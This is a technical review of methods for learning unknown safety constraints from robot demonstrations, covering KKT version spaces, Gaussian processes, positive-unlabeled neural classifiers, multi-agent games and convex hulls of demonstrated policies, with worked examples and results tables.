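1. If a constraint makes a demonstration globally optimal, it also makes it locally optimal, so the KKT conditions hold.
2. Every constraint in the second learner's version space is therefore in the first learner's too.
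3. An intersection over fewer constraints is at least as large, so the second learner's guaranteed sets contain the first's.

The second learner can infer much more. For the robot that stopped at (0, 1), the KKT conditions allow an obstacle as thin as a line, so they don't prove any area unsafe. The 2018 method concluded that every point within reach and less than 1 metre from the origin was unsafe. Chou and colleagues give a similar example with a single box, but they also show a case where the learner recovers the whole obstacle under either kind of optimality because it assumes the obstacle is one box. Without that assumption, two thin horizontal lines could also explain the demonstrations.

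Chou and colleagues state the theorem more broadly, comparing everything that could be learned from some set of locally optimal demonstrations with everything that could be learned from some set of globally optimal ones. Their proof, like the one above, covers only learners who see the same demonstrations, and the broader claim can fail. Suppose the trolley has two possible marks, at 0 and 5, and its cost is the smaller of $x^2$ and $(x-5)^2 + 1$. The limit is again 3. The global optimum is to park at 0, which shows only that the limit isn't below 0. An operator who heads for 5 and stops at 3 has found only a local optimum, but the KKT conditions determine the limit exactly. A learner that mistook this stop for a global optimum would conclude that 0 was unsafe because it has a lower cost. No upper limit can allow 3 and forbid 0, so the learner's version space would be empty.

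In practice the second learner has only a sample of the lower-cost trajectories, so step 1 no longer leads to step 2. If the trolley has one mark at 5 and the learner samples stops at 3.5 and 4.2, it can conclude only that the limit is below 3.5. The KKT conditions use the slope of the cost at the demonstration and give a limit of exactly 3. Their advantage is greater with nonlinear dynamics, which make useful samples hard to find.

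### When the cost is uncertain

The learner can treat the cost's weights as unknowns too. If the cost is a weighted sum of known terms, its gradient is linear in the weights, so the problem is still a mixed-integer linear program. A state is guaranteed safe only if it is safe under every combination of constraint and weights that fits the demonstrations. More uncertainty about the cost can never enlarge the guaranteed sets.

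In the experiment described in the first section, two uncertain weights left both guaranteed sets empty, while 20 did no harm. The ranges of the weights explain the difference. Let $\Delta x_t$ and $\Delta y_t$ be the system's movements at step $t$ as it goes around a box. The first family of costs was

$$\sum_t \left(\gamma_1\, \Delta x_t^2 + \gamma_2\, \Delta y_t^2\right), \qquad -5 \le \gamma_1, \gamma_2 \le 5.$$

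With both weights at −1, the detours around the box are locally optimal even if there is no box.

The second family used the movements raised to every even power from 2 to 20, which gave it 20 weights, each between 0.001 and 5. None of these costs can explain the detours without an obstacle.

Removing the negative weights from the first family wouldn't have been enough, because both weights could still be zero. Every trajectory would then be optimal, and nothing could be proved unsafe from the demonstrations, again as with the all-zero reward in inverse reinforcement learning. The second family's minimum of 0.001 excludes this case.

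### A bartender and a quadrotor

Chou and colleagues tested the method on two larger problems.

| | Bartender arm | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown constraint parameters | 15 | 23 |
| Demonstrations | 5, by people | 6, computed |
| Time to recover a constraint | 17.2 seconds | 19.4 seconds |
| Average time per query, for two kinds of query | 16.4 and 12.1 seconds | 26.6 and 43.0 seconds |

The bartender is a simulated arm with seven joints that brings a drink to a customer. It must keep the drink from spilling, avoid the bar top and a cabinet, and stay out of a box around the customer, who might find large sweeping movements aggressive. Five parameters describe the furniture, six limit the hand's orientation, and four describe the box. People gave the demonstrations in virtual reality, and the learner assumed they were trying to keep total joint movement small.

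The whole arm has to avoid the furniture, so Chou and colleagues checked 18 points along it at every step. The method recovered the true safe and unsafe sets. They compared it with their 2019 sampling method, which could use only a few sampled trajectories because the 18 points multiplied its number of variables by 18. The older method learned the limits on orientation fairly well but did not identify the bar top and cabinet as unsafe. Its accuracy also dipped at times because some of the lower-cost trajectories it labelled unsafe were safe.

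The quadrotor carried a delicate load past two buildings. The learner had to find the buildings' dimensions and the limits on the drone's orientation, angular velocity and control inputs. It first modeled the buildings as one box, then added a second when no single box was consistent with the demonstrations. The cost function penalized changes in position and angular velocity, with true weights all equal to 1. The KKT method was given only a range of 0.01 to 3 for each weight, while the sampling method was given the exact cost function.

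The two methods did about equally well on some of the simpler limits, such as the safe range of angular velocities. The sampling method did worse on the buildings and on the unsafe sets, and its accuracy varied widely as demonstrations were added. When a sampled trajectory might have violated several unknown constraints, the solver could attribute the violation to a different one each time the data changed.

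The quadrotor test favors the KKT method because a trajectory optimizer produced the demonstrations, so they should satisfy the KKT conditions almost exactly. The bartender test is better evidence of how the method handles human demonstrations, but it includes only five, all of one kind of task.

### Demonstrators who miss the local optimum

Human demonstrations rarely satisfy the local optimality conditions exactly. Chou and colleagues therefore still require the demonstrations to be safe and the multipliers to be non-negative, but only penalize violations of stationarity and complementary slackness. The learner looks for the constraint with the smallest total violation.

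Suppose the trolley's limit is 3.1 metres, and one operator stops there while another stops at 3. The two stops require different limits, so no single limit satisfies the exact conditions for both. A limit below 3.1 would make the first stop unsafe. A limit of 3.1 satisfies the conditions for the first stop and leaves a violation of 0.4 for the second. Any higher limit increases the total violation, so the learner correctly chooses 3.1.

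The penalty doesn't help if every demonstrator is too cautious. If the limit is 4 but the only operator stops at 3, a limit of 3 satisfies all the conditions exactly. The learner then wrongly marks positions between 3 and 4 as guaranteed unsafe, even though the operator's cost was four times the minimum. The 2018 method could handle a demonstrator known to be within, say, 10 per cent of the minimum cost. Chou and colleagues found no equivalent here, because the size of a KKT violation generally doesn't indicate how much lower the demonstrator's cost could have been. They therefore offer no guarantee for suboptimal demonstrations, though they found that the recovered sets still tended to be conservative.

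A demonstrator may also have a good reason to hold back. *Learning Constraints from Stochastic Partially-Observed Closed-Loop Demonstrations* (Chiu, Zhang and Chou, 2025) considers demonstrators who correct their movements using noisy measurements and leave a margin for the worst possible disturbance. If the trolley can drift by 0.2 metres, an operator with a limit of 3 metres will aim for 2.8. The original method would infer a limit of 2.8, which a run that drifted to 2.9 would contradict. Chiu and colleagues instead write the KKT conditions for the problem that includes the margin, which gives the correct limit of 3.

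Chiu and colleagues prove that the method never overestimates the set of control policies that are safe under every possible disturbance. They also prove that if transmission errors corrupt the recorded data, the error in the recovered control policy grows only in proportion to those errors. The learner must know how large the disturbances can be. They tested the method only in simulation.

### Several agents

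When two robots pass each other in a corridor, each one's best path depends on the other's. Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) extended the 2020 method to such interactions in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*. They assume the demonstrations are local Nash equilibria, in which no agent can improve its own objective by slightly changing its path within the constraints while the others keep to theirs. Each agent then satisfies its own KKT conditions, and the learner solves all the agents' conditions together.

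Suppose two trolleys on one rail must stay at least some unknown distance apart. Their marks are at 5 and 6 metres, but they stop at 4.5 and 6.5. Each is half a metre from its mark, so each has a multiplier of 1. Because this is not zero, the trolleys must be as close together as the rule allows, so the required distance is 2 metres.

The proof that the guaranteed sets are conservative carries over, except that each set now contains joint trajectories of all the agents. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if other constraints always stop the agents before they reach part of the unknown constraint, no locally optimal demonstration can reveal where that part is. This holds for a single agent as well. For example, if the rail ends at 10 metres, the behaviour is the same whether the unknown limit is at 12 metres or 15.

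In simulation, the method recovered rules about keeping a safe distance, staying close together and keeping another robot in sight. Solving time depended more on the shape of the safety zones than on the number of agents. With circular zones, the solver took 0.03 seconds for two agents and 6.24 seconds for 100. With box-shaped zones, which require a choice between faces, it took 5.37 seconds for only ten agents.

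Zhang and colleagues also applied the 2020 method to one of three interacting quadcopters and treated the other two as moving obstacles. It failed to recover the constraint and wrongly indicated that the demonstrations were suboptimal, while the multi-agent method recovered the constraint exactly. In another test, the true safety zone was an ellipse, but the learner assumed a union of boxes. Three boxes approximated the ellipse well and satisfied the KKT conditions exactly. The guarantee requires the hypothesis class to contain the true constraint, and a perfect fit doesn't show that it does.

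They also compared their method with one that learns a penalty for being close to another agent. Over 100 pairs of starts and goals, plans based on the learned constraint were always safe, while 36 per cent of those based on the penalty were unsafe. The penalty rose smoothly as the distance fell to zero and contained no minimum safe distance, so the comparison is little evidence of how penalties that include one would perform.

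### Without a model of the dynamics

Sampling methods can use a simulator as a black box, but the KKT conditions contain the derivatives of the dynamics, so using them requires a differentiable model. Chou and colleagues name this requirement as a shortcoming, along with an optimization program that grows in proportion to the number of demonstrations. *Learning General Continuous Constraint from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2024) makes the same criticism and notes that such a model isn't always available.

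Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead take the derivatives from a learned model of the dynamics. They tested this on four simulated robots, each with one demonstration and one unknown number.

| Robot | True value | Recovered value |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 0.04 | 0.0484 |
| Quadcopter | 64 | 64 |
| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | −3.0 | −2.98 |
| BlockedAnt, a four-legged walker | −3.0 | −2.05 |

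For the last two robots, the number is the lowest position allowed along one axis. The learner therefore wrongly ruled out nearly a metre of safe ground for the walker, assuming positions are in metres. Zhang and colleagues link this error to the walker's demonstration, which violated the KKT conditions more than the others. A competing method that also learned from suboptimal trajectories estimated the walker's limit as −3.99, which would allow it into unsafe ground.

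*Inverse Safety Filtering* (2026) applies stationarity to a single decision instead of a whole trajectory. It considers a robot with a safety filter, which replaces an intended action with a nearby safe one. If another robot observes its state and knows both actions, it can infer the constraint from the difference between them:

$$u_{\text{safe}} - u_{\text{intended}} = \lambda\, \nabla_u h(s_{t+1}, \theta).$$

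Here $h$ is the function that defines the safety constraint, and $s_{t+1}$ is the next state. If no other constraint is active, the observer can compute $\theta$ directly from a formula, without a mixed-integer program. If other constraints are also active, such as a rule to stay in formation, the observer has to solve for $\theta$ numerically. If the filter leaves the robot's intended action unchanged, the observer can't tell from that action where the boundary is.

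## Constraints without a fixed shape, from 2020

The box methods can keep the whole version space because a few numbers describe each candidate constraint. A few numbers can't describe the outline of a tree, and a rule like "fill the cup before you deliver it" isn't a region. For constraints like these, the learner may have to replace the exact version space with a larger set, a sample or a single fitted constraint. In the road example from the first section, every limit from 52 up to 60 km/h fitted the recordings, and the exact version space and its three replacements would certify different speeds.

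| What the learner keeps | Example | Highest speed it certifies |
|---|---|---|
| The exact version space | Limits from 52 up to 60 | 52 |
| A larger set (an outer approximation) | Limits from 50 up to 62 | 50 |
| A sample | Limits of 54 and 57 | 54 |
| One fitted constraint | A limit of 56 | 56 |

If the true limit is 53, the last two learners certify an illegal speed. In general, if $F_{\text{sample}} \subseteq F \subseteq F_{\text{outer}}$, then

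$$\bigcap_{\theta \in F_{\text{outer}}} S(\theta) \;\subseteq\; \bigcap_{\theta \in F} S(\theta) \;\subseteq\; \bigcap_{\theta \in F_{\text{sample}}} S(\theta).$$

An outer approximation of the version space, such as the relaxed KKT program, can only make the learner more conservative. A sample from the version space can miss constraints that are consistent with the demonstrations, so the learner may treat unsafe behavior as safe.

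*Safe End-to-end Learning-based Robot Autonomy via Integrated Perception, Planning, and Control* (Chou, 2022) covers planning with both an infinite set of possible constraints and a finite sample of them. A sample can still support a statement about probability. If a trajectory violates constraints that together hold 5 per cent of the probability, the chance that 59 independently drawn constraints all allow it is $0.95^{59}$, or just under 5 per cent. This calculation fails if the planner designs the trajectory to satisfy those same 59 constraints, so checking the trajectory requires a fresh sample.

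### Rules about order and time

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) learns rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". Two parts of a formula may be unknown: the regions it mentions, such as the space around a cup, and the structure that specifies when to visit or avoid them.

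If the learner knows the structure, it can keep the exact version space for the regions. It applies the KKT conditions to each demonstration and uses binary variables to record which states lie inside which region. For each region, one guaranteed set contains the states that lie inside it under every consistent choice, and another contains the states that lie outside it under every consistent choice. Chou and colleagues prove that these sets are conservative. The demonstrator may visit the regions in an inefficient order, as long as the movements are locally optimal for that order.

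An unknown structure brings back the problem of "everything is allowed". A formula that is always true fits every demonstration, so the learner has to assume that the demonstrator also chose a good order. Chou and colleagues assume that the demonstration's cost is within a known margin of the global minimum, and search for a formula as follows:

1. Find a formula of the current length that fits the demonstrations and rejects every counterexample found so far.
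2. Plan a trajectory that satisfies this formula. If its cost is below the demonstration's by more than the margin, the true rule must forbid it, so add it to the counterexamples.
3. Stop if no such trajectory exists. If no formula of the current length remains, allow a longer one.

Requiring spec-optimality, a weaker condition than global optimality, can also narrow the search. It means roughly that the demonstrator doesn't take a less efficient trajectory to visit or avoid a region unless the formula requires it. The formulas that meet this condition include all those that make the demonstrations globally optimal, so they form an outer approximation of that set.

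The search returns only the shortest remaining formula, which may leave out a requirement. In one test, a robot had to visit a mug, then a coffee machine, then a goal. After one demonstration, the learner missed the rule that coffee comes before the goal, because that order was already the most efficient on that floor plan. It learned the rule from a second demonstration, on a floor plan where the robot had to double back for the coffee.

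The proof that the search succeeds assumes that the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory if one exists. The planner that Chou and colleagues use for nonlinear systems can miss one, and the search may then accept a formula that is too permissive.

They also tested the method on a seven-joint arm that prepares a drink, with two human demonstrations and approximate locations for the regions. The first candidate formula let the arm visit the tap and the cup in either order and tilt the cup on the way to the customer. Trajectories with a lower objective value than the demonstrations ruled this formula out, and the third candidate was correct. Each candidate took 30 minutes.

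For a quadrotor inspecting three places around a building, four demonstrations were enough to recover the formula, the regions and the cost weights in 44 minutes. The guaranteed sets matched the true regions exactly, but Chou and colleagues computed them while holding the learned structure fixed. After only one demonstration, the method confused the building with one of the places to inspect, so a guarantee based on that structure would have been unreliable.

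### From boundary points to a Gaussian process

Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021), in *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, deal with regions of unknown shape. They describe the constraint with an unknown function $g$, where a state $s$ is safe if $g(s) \le 0$. They use the KKT conditions to find points on the boundary before choosing how to represent the rest of it.

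Consider again the robot that stopped at (0, 1) to avoid a round pillar at the origin. The learner works in four steps:

1. **Find boundary points.** At each demonstrated state, the learner removes the unknown constraint and tests whether the other KKT conditions can still hold. At (0, 1) the cost would fall if the robot moved down, and no known constraint prevents that. The unknown constraint must therefore be active, so $g(0, 1) = 0$.
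2. **Find the slope.** The learner sets the multiplier to 1 and solves for the gradient of $g$. The cost's gradient is (0, 4), so the gradient of $g$ is (0, −4), which points straight into the pillar. The true gradient may be longer or shorter, but it has the same direction.
3. **Discard ambiguous slopes.** If another constraint is active, such as a steering limit, several directions may satisfy the conditions. The learner keeps a point only if it can show that no other direction fits.
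4. **Fill in the rest.** The learner fits a Gaussian process to the remaining values and slopes. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions, which gives a mean and a standard deviation for $g$ at every state. The standard deviation generally grows with distance from the data.

The boundary test misses points beside a flat wall, where the shortest path would be straight even without the wall.

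### What replaces the guarantee

To use the learned constraint, the planner grows a tree of trajectories from the start. It adds a state only if the whole path leading to it is probably safe:

$$\Pr\big(g(s_1) \le 0, \dots, g(s_K) \le 0 \mid \text{data}\big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

A version space lets the learner conclude that some states are safe, provided the true constraint belongs to the hypothesis class. Here the learner instead assumes that the true constraint is a random draw from the Gaussian process, so it can conclude only that a trajectory is safe with probability at least $1-\delta$. Setting $\delta$ to zero would rule out every plan, because a Gaussian distribution always leaves some chance that $g$ is positive. Even demonstrated states aren't certain to be safe under the model, so Chou and colleagues add a training penalty that pushes the model towards predicting them as safe.

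The probability also describes uncertainty about the constraint, not random variation between trips. If a plan has a 90 per cent chance of being safe but actually crosses an obstacle, a robot that repeats it exactly will hit the obstacle every time.

Chou and colleagues compared the Gaussian process with their earlier box-based KKT method and a neural network fitted to the same boundary data. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of states wrongly called safe, then the percentage wrongly called unsafe. In the column with a margin, a state counts as safe only if $g$ is at least two standard deviations below zero.

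| Unknown constraint | Demonstrations | Gaussian process | With margin | Boxes | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hollow cup, point robot | 4 | 0.004 / 0.02 | 0 / 3.5 | 22.6 / 5.3 | 52.7 / 0 |
| High ground, 5-dimensional car | 9 | 1.7 / 0.4 | 0.07 / 64.8 | 5.9 / 0.1 | 15.6 / 0 |
| Two boxes, 12-dimensional quadrotor | 24 | 3.2 / 1.6 | 0.2 / 86.6 | 0 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Tree, 12-dimensional quadrotor | 25 | 0.6 / 0.7 | 0.004 / 31.4 | 14.9 / 0.2 | 23.4 / 0 |
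| Obstacle for a three-joint arm | 50 | 1.4 / 0.7 | 0.01 / 70.6 | 17.2 / 0.8 | 15.0 / 0.2 |

The boxes did worst on shapes they fit poorly, and were perfect when the obstacle was two boxes and the learner had that information. They might have done better with more solving time, since Chou and colleagues stopped the solver after one hour for the car, two for the tree and six for the arm. The test used a single fitted union of boxes instead of the guaranteed sets, so it doesn't measure how often a version space would have classified an unsafe state as safe.

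The margin nearly eliminates the dangerous errors, but the learner then rejects much of the space far from the demonstrations. The guaranteed-safe set is therefore still small with a Gaussian process, though the user can decide how much risk to accept for a larger one.

For the car and the tree, plans had to be safe with a probability of at least 0.9, and all 11 plans shown were safe. Eleven plans are too few to check that probability. If each plan independently had a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe, all 11 would still be safe almost a third of the time.

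### Neural networks and unlabelled states

Neural networks can represent more complicated boundaries, and methods that use them usually fit a single constraint. Many of these methods use inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which alternates between training a policy to maximize reward under the current constraint and training a classifier to separate the policy's states from the demonstrated ones. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) uses this procedure to learn a function that helps a controller stay inside a safe set.

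The classifier's training labels are often wrong, because a trajectory that earns too much reward may be unsafe at only one state. Peng and Billard (2024), in *Learning Constraint Network from Demonstrations via Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Memory Replay*, therefore treat the policy's states as unlabelled, meaning that each could be safe or unsafe. Let $f$ be the fraction of safe states in the training data that come from demonstrations. If demonstrations are a random selection of the safe states, then

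$$\Pr(\text{demonstrated} \mid s) = f \cdot \Pr(\text{safe} \mid s).$$

If $f$ is 0.4, a state that is certainly safe has only a 40 per cent chance of coming from a demonstration, so a classifier with the usual 50 per cent threshold would label it unsafe. Lowering the threshold to 20 per cent corrects this, but only if the policy and the demonstrator visit safe states in similar proportions. If the policy goes round the other side of an obstacle, where no demonstrator went, the classifier will label the safe states there unsafe.

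Peng and Billard also found that a network can forget part of a constraint. Once the policy learns to avoid an unsafe region, new training data no longer include that region, and the network may start to classify it as safe. To prevent this, they store the states most likely to be unsafe and reuse them. A version space doesn't need this remedy, because a constraint stays eliminated once the data rule it out.

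*Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* replaced the assumption about proportions with a distance threshold. The learner labels a state on a high-reward trajectory unsafe if it is farther than the threshold from every demonstrated state. Suppose the demonstrations visited states 2 and 3, a higher-reward trajectory visits 2.5 and 9, and the threshold is 1. The learner labels 9 unsafe and leaves 2.5 unlabelled. If the only obstacle is a narrow one at 2.5, the label at 9 is false, and the classifier will probably classify 2.5 as safe because it lies between two safe states.

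Peng and Billard compared this method with maximum-entropy constraint learning, which Malik, Anwar and colleagues introduced in 2021. In one test, a robot hand had to obey unknown speed limits along three axes. From 30 demonstrations, the distance method reached a coverage of 0.87 and broke the true limits on 3.5 per cent of steps, while the older method reached 0.77 and broke them on 28.1 per cent. But these limits form a box, and a learner given that shape could have used the highest demonstrated speed along each axis as its limit, without ever certifying an illegal speed.

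The distance method had the best coverage and the second-best violation rate of the four methods tested on a simulated 18-dimensional cheetah that had to stay on one side of a wall. Peng and Billard set the threshold by assuming that about 80 per cent of the states an unconstrained policy visited were unsafe. A user with a new task may have no basis for such an estimate.

A low violation rate doesn't show that the learner has found the right constraint. When the hand had to avoid tall cylinders, the policy entered the unsafe region on only 0.47 per cent of steps, but less than half of the space that the network marked as unsafe was actually unsafe. The policy was safe partly because the learned obstacles were too large. Even this rate means almost one unsafe step in every two trips of 100 steps. *ILCL* (2025), which learns temporal-logic constraints, uses a stricter measure that counts an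 episode as a violation if any step breaks the rule.

The violation rate also depends on how well the policy was trained. When Peng and Billard reran an experiment by Malik and colleagues, the maximum-entropy method and an ordinary classifier learned equally accurate constraints. The classifier's policy earned less reward only because the training algorithm kept increasing its penalty.

*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* lists a different weakness in its method, which is that the quality of its simulated alternatives depends on how accurate the learned dynamics are away from the demonstrations. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, focus on the policy instead. Their method scores each action by combining its expected reward with its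 assessed safety, and accepts some potentially unsafe steps in exchange for trajectories with much higher rewards.

### What flexibility costs

A more flexible hypothesis class is more likely to contain the true constraint, but it supports fewer conclusions. In the most flexible class, any set of states could be unsafe. The learner can then classify only the states that a demonstration or a lower-cost trajectory visited, as on the 2018 grid. In a continuous space, a finite set of points has no area, so almost every state stays ambiguous.

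A learner with such a class needs an additional assumption to make its other predictions. The Gaussian process assumes that $g$ is smooth, and the distance method assumes that states far from the demonstrations are unsafe if they earn too much reward. These assumptions can work much better than a badly chosen box, as the tree shows. But they don't restore the guarantee, and a false assumption may be harder to notice. If no single box fits the data, the solver reports that the program has no solution, whereas a neural network always returns an answer.

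One way to reveal the ambiguity is to train several networks and see where they disagree. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) does this for a related problem, predicting the effects of a controller's safety settings. It trains an ensemble of networks from different random starting points and measures uncertainty by the spread of their predictions. As of October 2026, no established method appears to do the same for a set of neural constraints consistent with safe demonstrations. *ILCL* learns five or ten constraints per task from different random seeds, but uses them as repeated trials to evaluate the method.

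An ensemble of constraints would still be a sample from the version space. If two networks fit all the evidence and disagree about a state, that state is certainly ambiguous. Agreement doesn't rule out ambiguity, because networks with the same design and training data can share the same mistake.

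## Convex hulls of demonstrated policies when rewards are unknown, 2023

Most of the methods described so far need to know what each demonstrator wanted, at least up to a few weights. Drivers share the same rules but have different destinations and habits, and nobody records their aims. CoCoRL (Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning), a 2023 method, learns the shared rules from such demonstrators. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, assume only that the demonstrations are safe, and they average whole policies instead of states.

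Averaging the positions of two safe demonstrations can put a robot inside a pillar, as it did with hulls of states. Averaging their policies avoids this, because the robot can pick one of the two at random before each trip and follow it all the way.

### Why an average of safe policies is safe

The setting is a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in which an agent maximizes a reward while keeping the expected total of each cost within a limit. The learner isn't given the rewards, the costs or the limits. It is given features $f(s,a)$, which are numbers that describe each state $s$ and action $a$. Each cost is assumed to be a weighted sum of these features, $c_j(s,a) = \phi_j \cdot f(s,a)$, with unknown weights $\phi_j$.

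The feature expectations $f(\pi)$ are the expected discounted totals of the features when the agent follows policy $\pi$. Because the costs are linear, the expected total of cost $j$ depends on the policy only through these:

$$J_j(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\Big] = \phi_j \cdot f(\pi).$$

A policy is safe if $J_j(\pi) \le \xi_j$ for every cost, where $\xi_j$ is the limit. Now take safe demonstrated policies $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_k$, and any policy $\pi$ whose feature expectations are a weighted average of theirs, with non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ that add up to 1. Then

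$$J_j(\pi) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, \phi_j \cdot f(\pi_i) \le \sum_i \lambda_i\, \xi_j = \xi_j.$$

So $\pi$ is safe too. The guaranteed-safe set contains every policy whose feature expectations lie in the convex hull of the demonstrated ones. The learner can build this hull without knowing the number of costs. The demonstrators can be inefficient, because the proof only requires them to be safe. If there are finitely many states and actions, assuming that costs are linear is not restrictive, since the learner can use the discounted frequency of each state-action pair as a feature.

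### An example in the unit square

Suppose a hospital robot has two features, where $f_1$ is the share of its time it drives fast and $f_2$ is the share it spends in a busy corridor. It can achieve any pair of values between 0 and 1. The unknown rule is $f_1 + f_2 \le 1.5$, and three demonstrated policies have feature expectations (0, 0), (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1).

The hull is a triangle, and each of its sides is a linear limit on the feature expectations:

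$$f_1 - 2f_2 \le 0, \qquad f_2 - 2f_1 \le 0, \qquad f_1 + f_2 \le 1.5.$$

These limits have the same form as the constraints of a CMDP. The learner can therefore treat $f_1 - 2f_2$ as a cost with a limit of 0, do the same for the other sides, add a new reward, and solve the resulting CMDP with an ordinary constrained reinforcement-learning algorithm. In this example, the last limit is the true rule, and the other two exist only because there are so few demonstrations.

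Regret is the best return in the true safe set minus the best return in the hull. The table lists regret for three new rewards, before and after a fourth demonstration at (1, 0).

| New reward | Best safe return | Best return in the triangle | Regret | Regret after adding (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f_1 + f_2$ | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| $f_1 - f_2$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $f_2 - f_1$ | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

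The triangle covers 43 per cent of the true safe set, and the fourth demonstration raises this to 71 per cent. The learner would need a demonstration at (0, 1) to remove the remaining regret.

A linear reward is always maximized at some corner of the hull, and every corner is a demonstration. So if the new reward is linear in the same features, the planner can't do better than repeat the best demonstration. The hull is more useful when the reward depends on something the constraints ignore, such as the robot's destination.

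### Why nothing larger is certain

Lindner and colleagues prove that no set of policies larger than the convex hull of the demonstrations is guaranteed to be safe. The hull could itself be the true safe set, because if every demonstrator's reward were zero, all the demonstrations would be optimal under that constraint. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the resulting constraint worst-case and pessimistic, because it treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe.

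This result allows cost weights of either sign, so the learner has to consider some odd rules. For example, the limit $f_1 - 2f_2 \le 0$ would require a robot that always drives fast to spend at least half its time in the busy corridor. If the learner knew that the rules only limit fast driving and corridor use, it could infer from (1, 0.5) that (1, 0) is also safe. Without that knowledge, the method can reject a policy for being more careful than any demonstrated policy.

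The demonstrations usually don't prove that any policy is unsafe either. If the learner knew that the demonstrator at (1, 0.5) had maximized $f_1 + f_2$ among safe policies, it could conclude that (0.9, 0.9) is unsafe, because its total is higher. But a demonstrator who valued fast driving five times as much as corridor time would prefer (1, 0.5), by 5.5 to 5.4, even if both were safe. A demonstrator whose reward is always zero might choose any safe policy. If the learner can't exclude such rewards, the guaranteed-unsafe set is empty.

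Lindner and colleagues recover an unsafe region by assuming that each demonstration is optimal for a linear reward, and that each demonstrator's reward ranks some demonstrations above others. Suppose there is only one feature and two demonstrations, with values 0.2 and 0.6. The demonstrator at 0.6 must prefer higher values, since otherwise 0.2 would be at least as good. Everything above 0.6 is therefore unsafe, and by the same reasoning, so is everything below 0.2. With more features, the unsafe policies form a cone at each demonstration, pointing away from the others. In the hospital example, all these cones lie outside the unit square, which the robot couldn't leave anyway.

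### How many demonstrations remove the regret

To prove that regret vanishes, Lindner and colleagues assume that every demonstration is optimal for a linear reward, and that the new rewards come from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. Let $N$ be the number of corners of the true safe set. Their theorem states that the regret is zero with probability at least $1-\delta$ once the number of demonstrations satisfies

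$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1 - \delta/N)}.$$

The proof uses the fact that every linear reward has an optimal corner. The planner can have regret only if no demonstrator has chosen the best corner for the new reward. If corner $v$ is best for a share $p_v$ of rewards, the probability that no demonstrator has chosen the best corner is at most $\sum_v p_v(1-p_v)^k$. Under the theorem's conditions, each of the $N$ terms is at most $\delta/N$. The theorem does not cover special cases where a reward has several equally good policies. In the hospital, for example, a demonstrator could maximize $f_1 + f_2$ without choosing a corner.

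The robot's true safe set has five corners: (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0.5), (0.5, 1) and (0, 1). For a failure probability of 0.1, the formula gives 194 demonstrations, which is far more than necessary. The term $p(1-p)^k$ is largest when $p = 1/(k+1)$, and this maximum is below 0.02 at $k = 18$, so 18 demonstrations already meet the proof's condition. If the five corners were equally popular, 11 would be enough.

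The number of corners can grow much faster than the number of features. With $d$ features and $n$ linear limits, there can be on the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ corners. This $n$ must include the environment's own limits, such as the sides of the unit square, because a single limit has no corners. If each of ten features must stay between zero and its own upper limit, the safe set is a box with 1,024 corners. The theorem then gives a figure of about 95,000 demonstrations, and the tighter calculation gives about 3,800. In a simple single-state simulation, Lindner and colleagues found that more features required more demonstrations, while the number of true constraints made no noticeable difference.

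They also prove a version for demonstrators who make mistakes but choose better policies with exponentially higher probability. With two features, a discount of 0.9, a rationality parameter of 1 and again five corners, it requires about 1.9 billion demonstrations. The proof also relies on a positive chance of demonstrating an exact corner. If policies vary continuously, that chance is zero, so the regret can approach zero as demonstrations accumulate but won't reach it after any fixed number.

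### When the learner sees only a few runs

So far the learner has had each policy's exact feature expectations, but in practice it has to estimate them from recorded runs. Suppose the robot at (1, 0.5) always drives fast and spends half its runs entirely in the busy corridor and the other half entirely outside it. A learner that sees one run will record either (1, 0) or (1, 1). If it records (1, 1), it will add that point to the hull and certify it as safe, even though it breaks the rule.

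Averaging over more runs makes the error small but doesn't remove it. Lindner and colleagues give a number of runs that keeps every cost within $\varepsilon$ of its limit with high probability. Their proof appears to omit a square from a standard inequality. If each cost is between 0 and 1 per step, the inequality gives

$$\frac{\log(nk/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

runs for each demonstrated policy, where $n$ is the number of true constraints. With four constraints, 200 policies, a discount of 0.9 and a failure probability of 0.1, keeping the error below 0.1 on totals that can reach 10 takes about 45,000 runs per policy. The formula in their theorem would give about 18,000 if there were four features. A real driver may supply only one trip.

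The learner can guarantee exact safety with high probability by drawing a confidence region around each estimate and certifying only what lies in every hull those regions allow. This is the same precaution used for inexact records in inverse optimization. The certified set can be empty if the regions are large, and finding it takes a lot of computation when there are more than three features.

### Why a shared penalty is not enough

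A learner could instead use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer rewards, and treat whatever the demonstrators have in common as a penalty for unsafe behaviour. Lindner and colleagues show that this can fail even in a problem with one state and two actions. Suppose the robot has to choose between two corridors and may use each for at most half of its trips. The only safe policy is to choose each corridor with equal probability.

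Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has to give both corridors the same reward, because otherwise the demonstrator's even split between them wouldn't be optimal. But with equal rewards, always using the same corridor is also optimal, even though it breaks the rule.

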